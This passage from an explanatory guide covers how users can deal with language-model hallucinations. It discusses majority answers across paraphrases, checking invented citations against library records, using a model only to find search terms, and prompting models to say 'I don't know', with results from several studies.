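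Sorting errors this way requires knowing the right answer, but a user who sees ten answers has to pick one without knowing it. For a typical correctable error, only about one paraphrase in six to eight seems to have produced the right answer, so the most frequent answer could easily be wrong. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's result on SimpleQA, where taking the majority answer across paraphrases was no more accurate than asking the original question. Disagreement among the answers is therefore a good reason to look for a source, but it does little to show which answer is true.

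### Checking a claim against its source

A repeated error can look just like a fact inside the model, but a document can contradict it. The names, dates and titles in an answer make good search terms, because they are specific and the user can compare them with a page. GPT-4o's invented reference to Adam Kalai's dissertation, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2002), shows how such a check could go:

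1. Search for the exact title in quotation marks. A real dissertation would probably appear in a library catalogue or on the author's website. This title may now appear only in articles that quote it as a fabrication, so it is important to open the results and not just count them.
2. If no catalogue lists it, drop the title and search for the parts that are more likely to be right, such as "Adam Kalai dissertation Carnegie Mellon". This should lead to the real title, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".
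3. Compare every detail. The university matches, but the title is different and the year is 2001.
4. If the answer used the reference to support a claim, find the passage that is supposed to support it.

The third step matters even when the title is real. The paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed to Andrej Karpathy exists, so a search for its title would find it, and only the author list shows the mistake. The fourth step matters for answers based on a web search, since the citation right after a claim often doesn't support that claim.

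There is good evidence that looking up titles exposes invented references. Topaz and colleagues found about 4,000 of them in biomedical papers this way. The evidence on searching more generally is mixed. Using a search engine protected people from the model's error in the car experiment, but opening web pages didn't help in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Neither experiment had people trace a particular claim to its original source. The advice to do that and the order of the steps above rest on reasoning about how fabrications arise.

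### Letting the model supply the search terms

A model can also help someone who doesn't know what to search for. Suppose a person wants to know who won the IEEE prize named after the inventor of the perceptron in 2010, but has forgotten what the prize is called. They could ask the model for its name, then search for "IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award recipients" and find the winner on the IEEE's own list. They would be using the model only to find the search terms, and wouldn't rely on it for the winner's name.

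An invented term does little harm here, because the search will probably find nothing relevant. A real term for the wrong thing is riskier. If the model named another IEEE prize, the user would find a real list of winners, but for the wrong prize. Asking the model for several possible terms, with a sentence on how they differ, makes that mistake easier to notice.

This advice also rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from systems that search with a model's hypothetical answer, and it is mixed. Those systems used the model's words automatically, whereas a person can reject a term that looks wrong.

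### Permission to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to invite a model to abstain is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'."

In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering any of the questions they should have declined, but the models also declined 10 percent of the questions they should have answered. In a separate test where abstaining was always correct, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 38 of 100 questions. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on that test, so the results mean little without the 10 percent figure for wrongly declined questions.

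The figures from Kalai and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect of letting a stronger model abstain. When free to abstain, Claude Opus 4.5 gave nine fewer correct answers and 24 fewer wrong ones per 100 SimpleQA questions, assuming that it answered everything when told to. Allowing abstention is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least three eighths as much harm as a right answer does good. It would not be worthwhile for someone who only wants candidate answers and can easily check every one.

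One model can give fewer wrong answers than another without giving fewer correct ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8 percent of the questions. Llama declined about 31 percent and got 30 percent wrong, while Gemma declined under 3 percent and got 59 percent wrong. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the same model declined more often, and nobody knows how many of the declined questions Llama would have got right.

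A prompt can also state the stakes. *I-CALM* (2026) describes prompts that give the payoffs for answering and for abstaining, an idea that follows from the scoring rules Kalai and colleagues proposed. The small models in Moon's tests responded strongly to an explicit offer to abstain but hardly at all to the stakes, so the explicit offer is probably safer with such models.

Inviting a model to say "I don't know" helps only when something in the model signals doubt. Kim and colleagues found that detection methods had particular trouble with persistent errors when the prompt had offered that option. The invitation probably removes many of the doubtful answers but leaves the confident errors, which still have to be checked against a source.

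Abstention also leaves the user without an answer. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. *KGHaluBench* argues that a model that declines should explain how to find reliable information. A user can ask for this in the same prompt, for example by adding "If you don't know, tell me what to search for."
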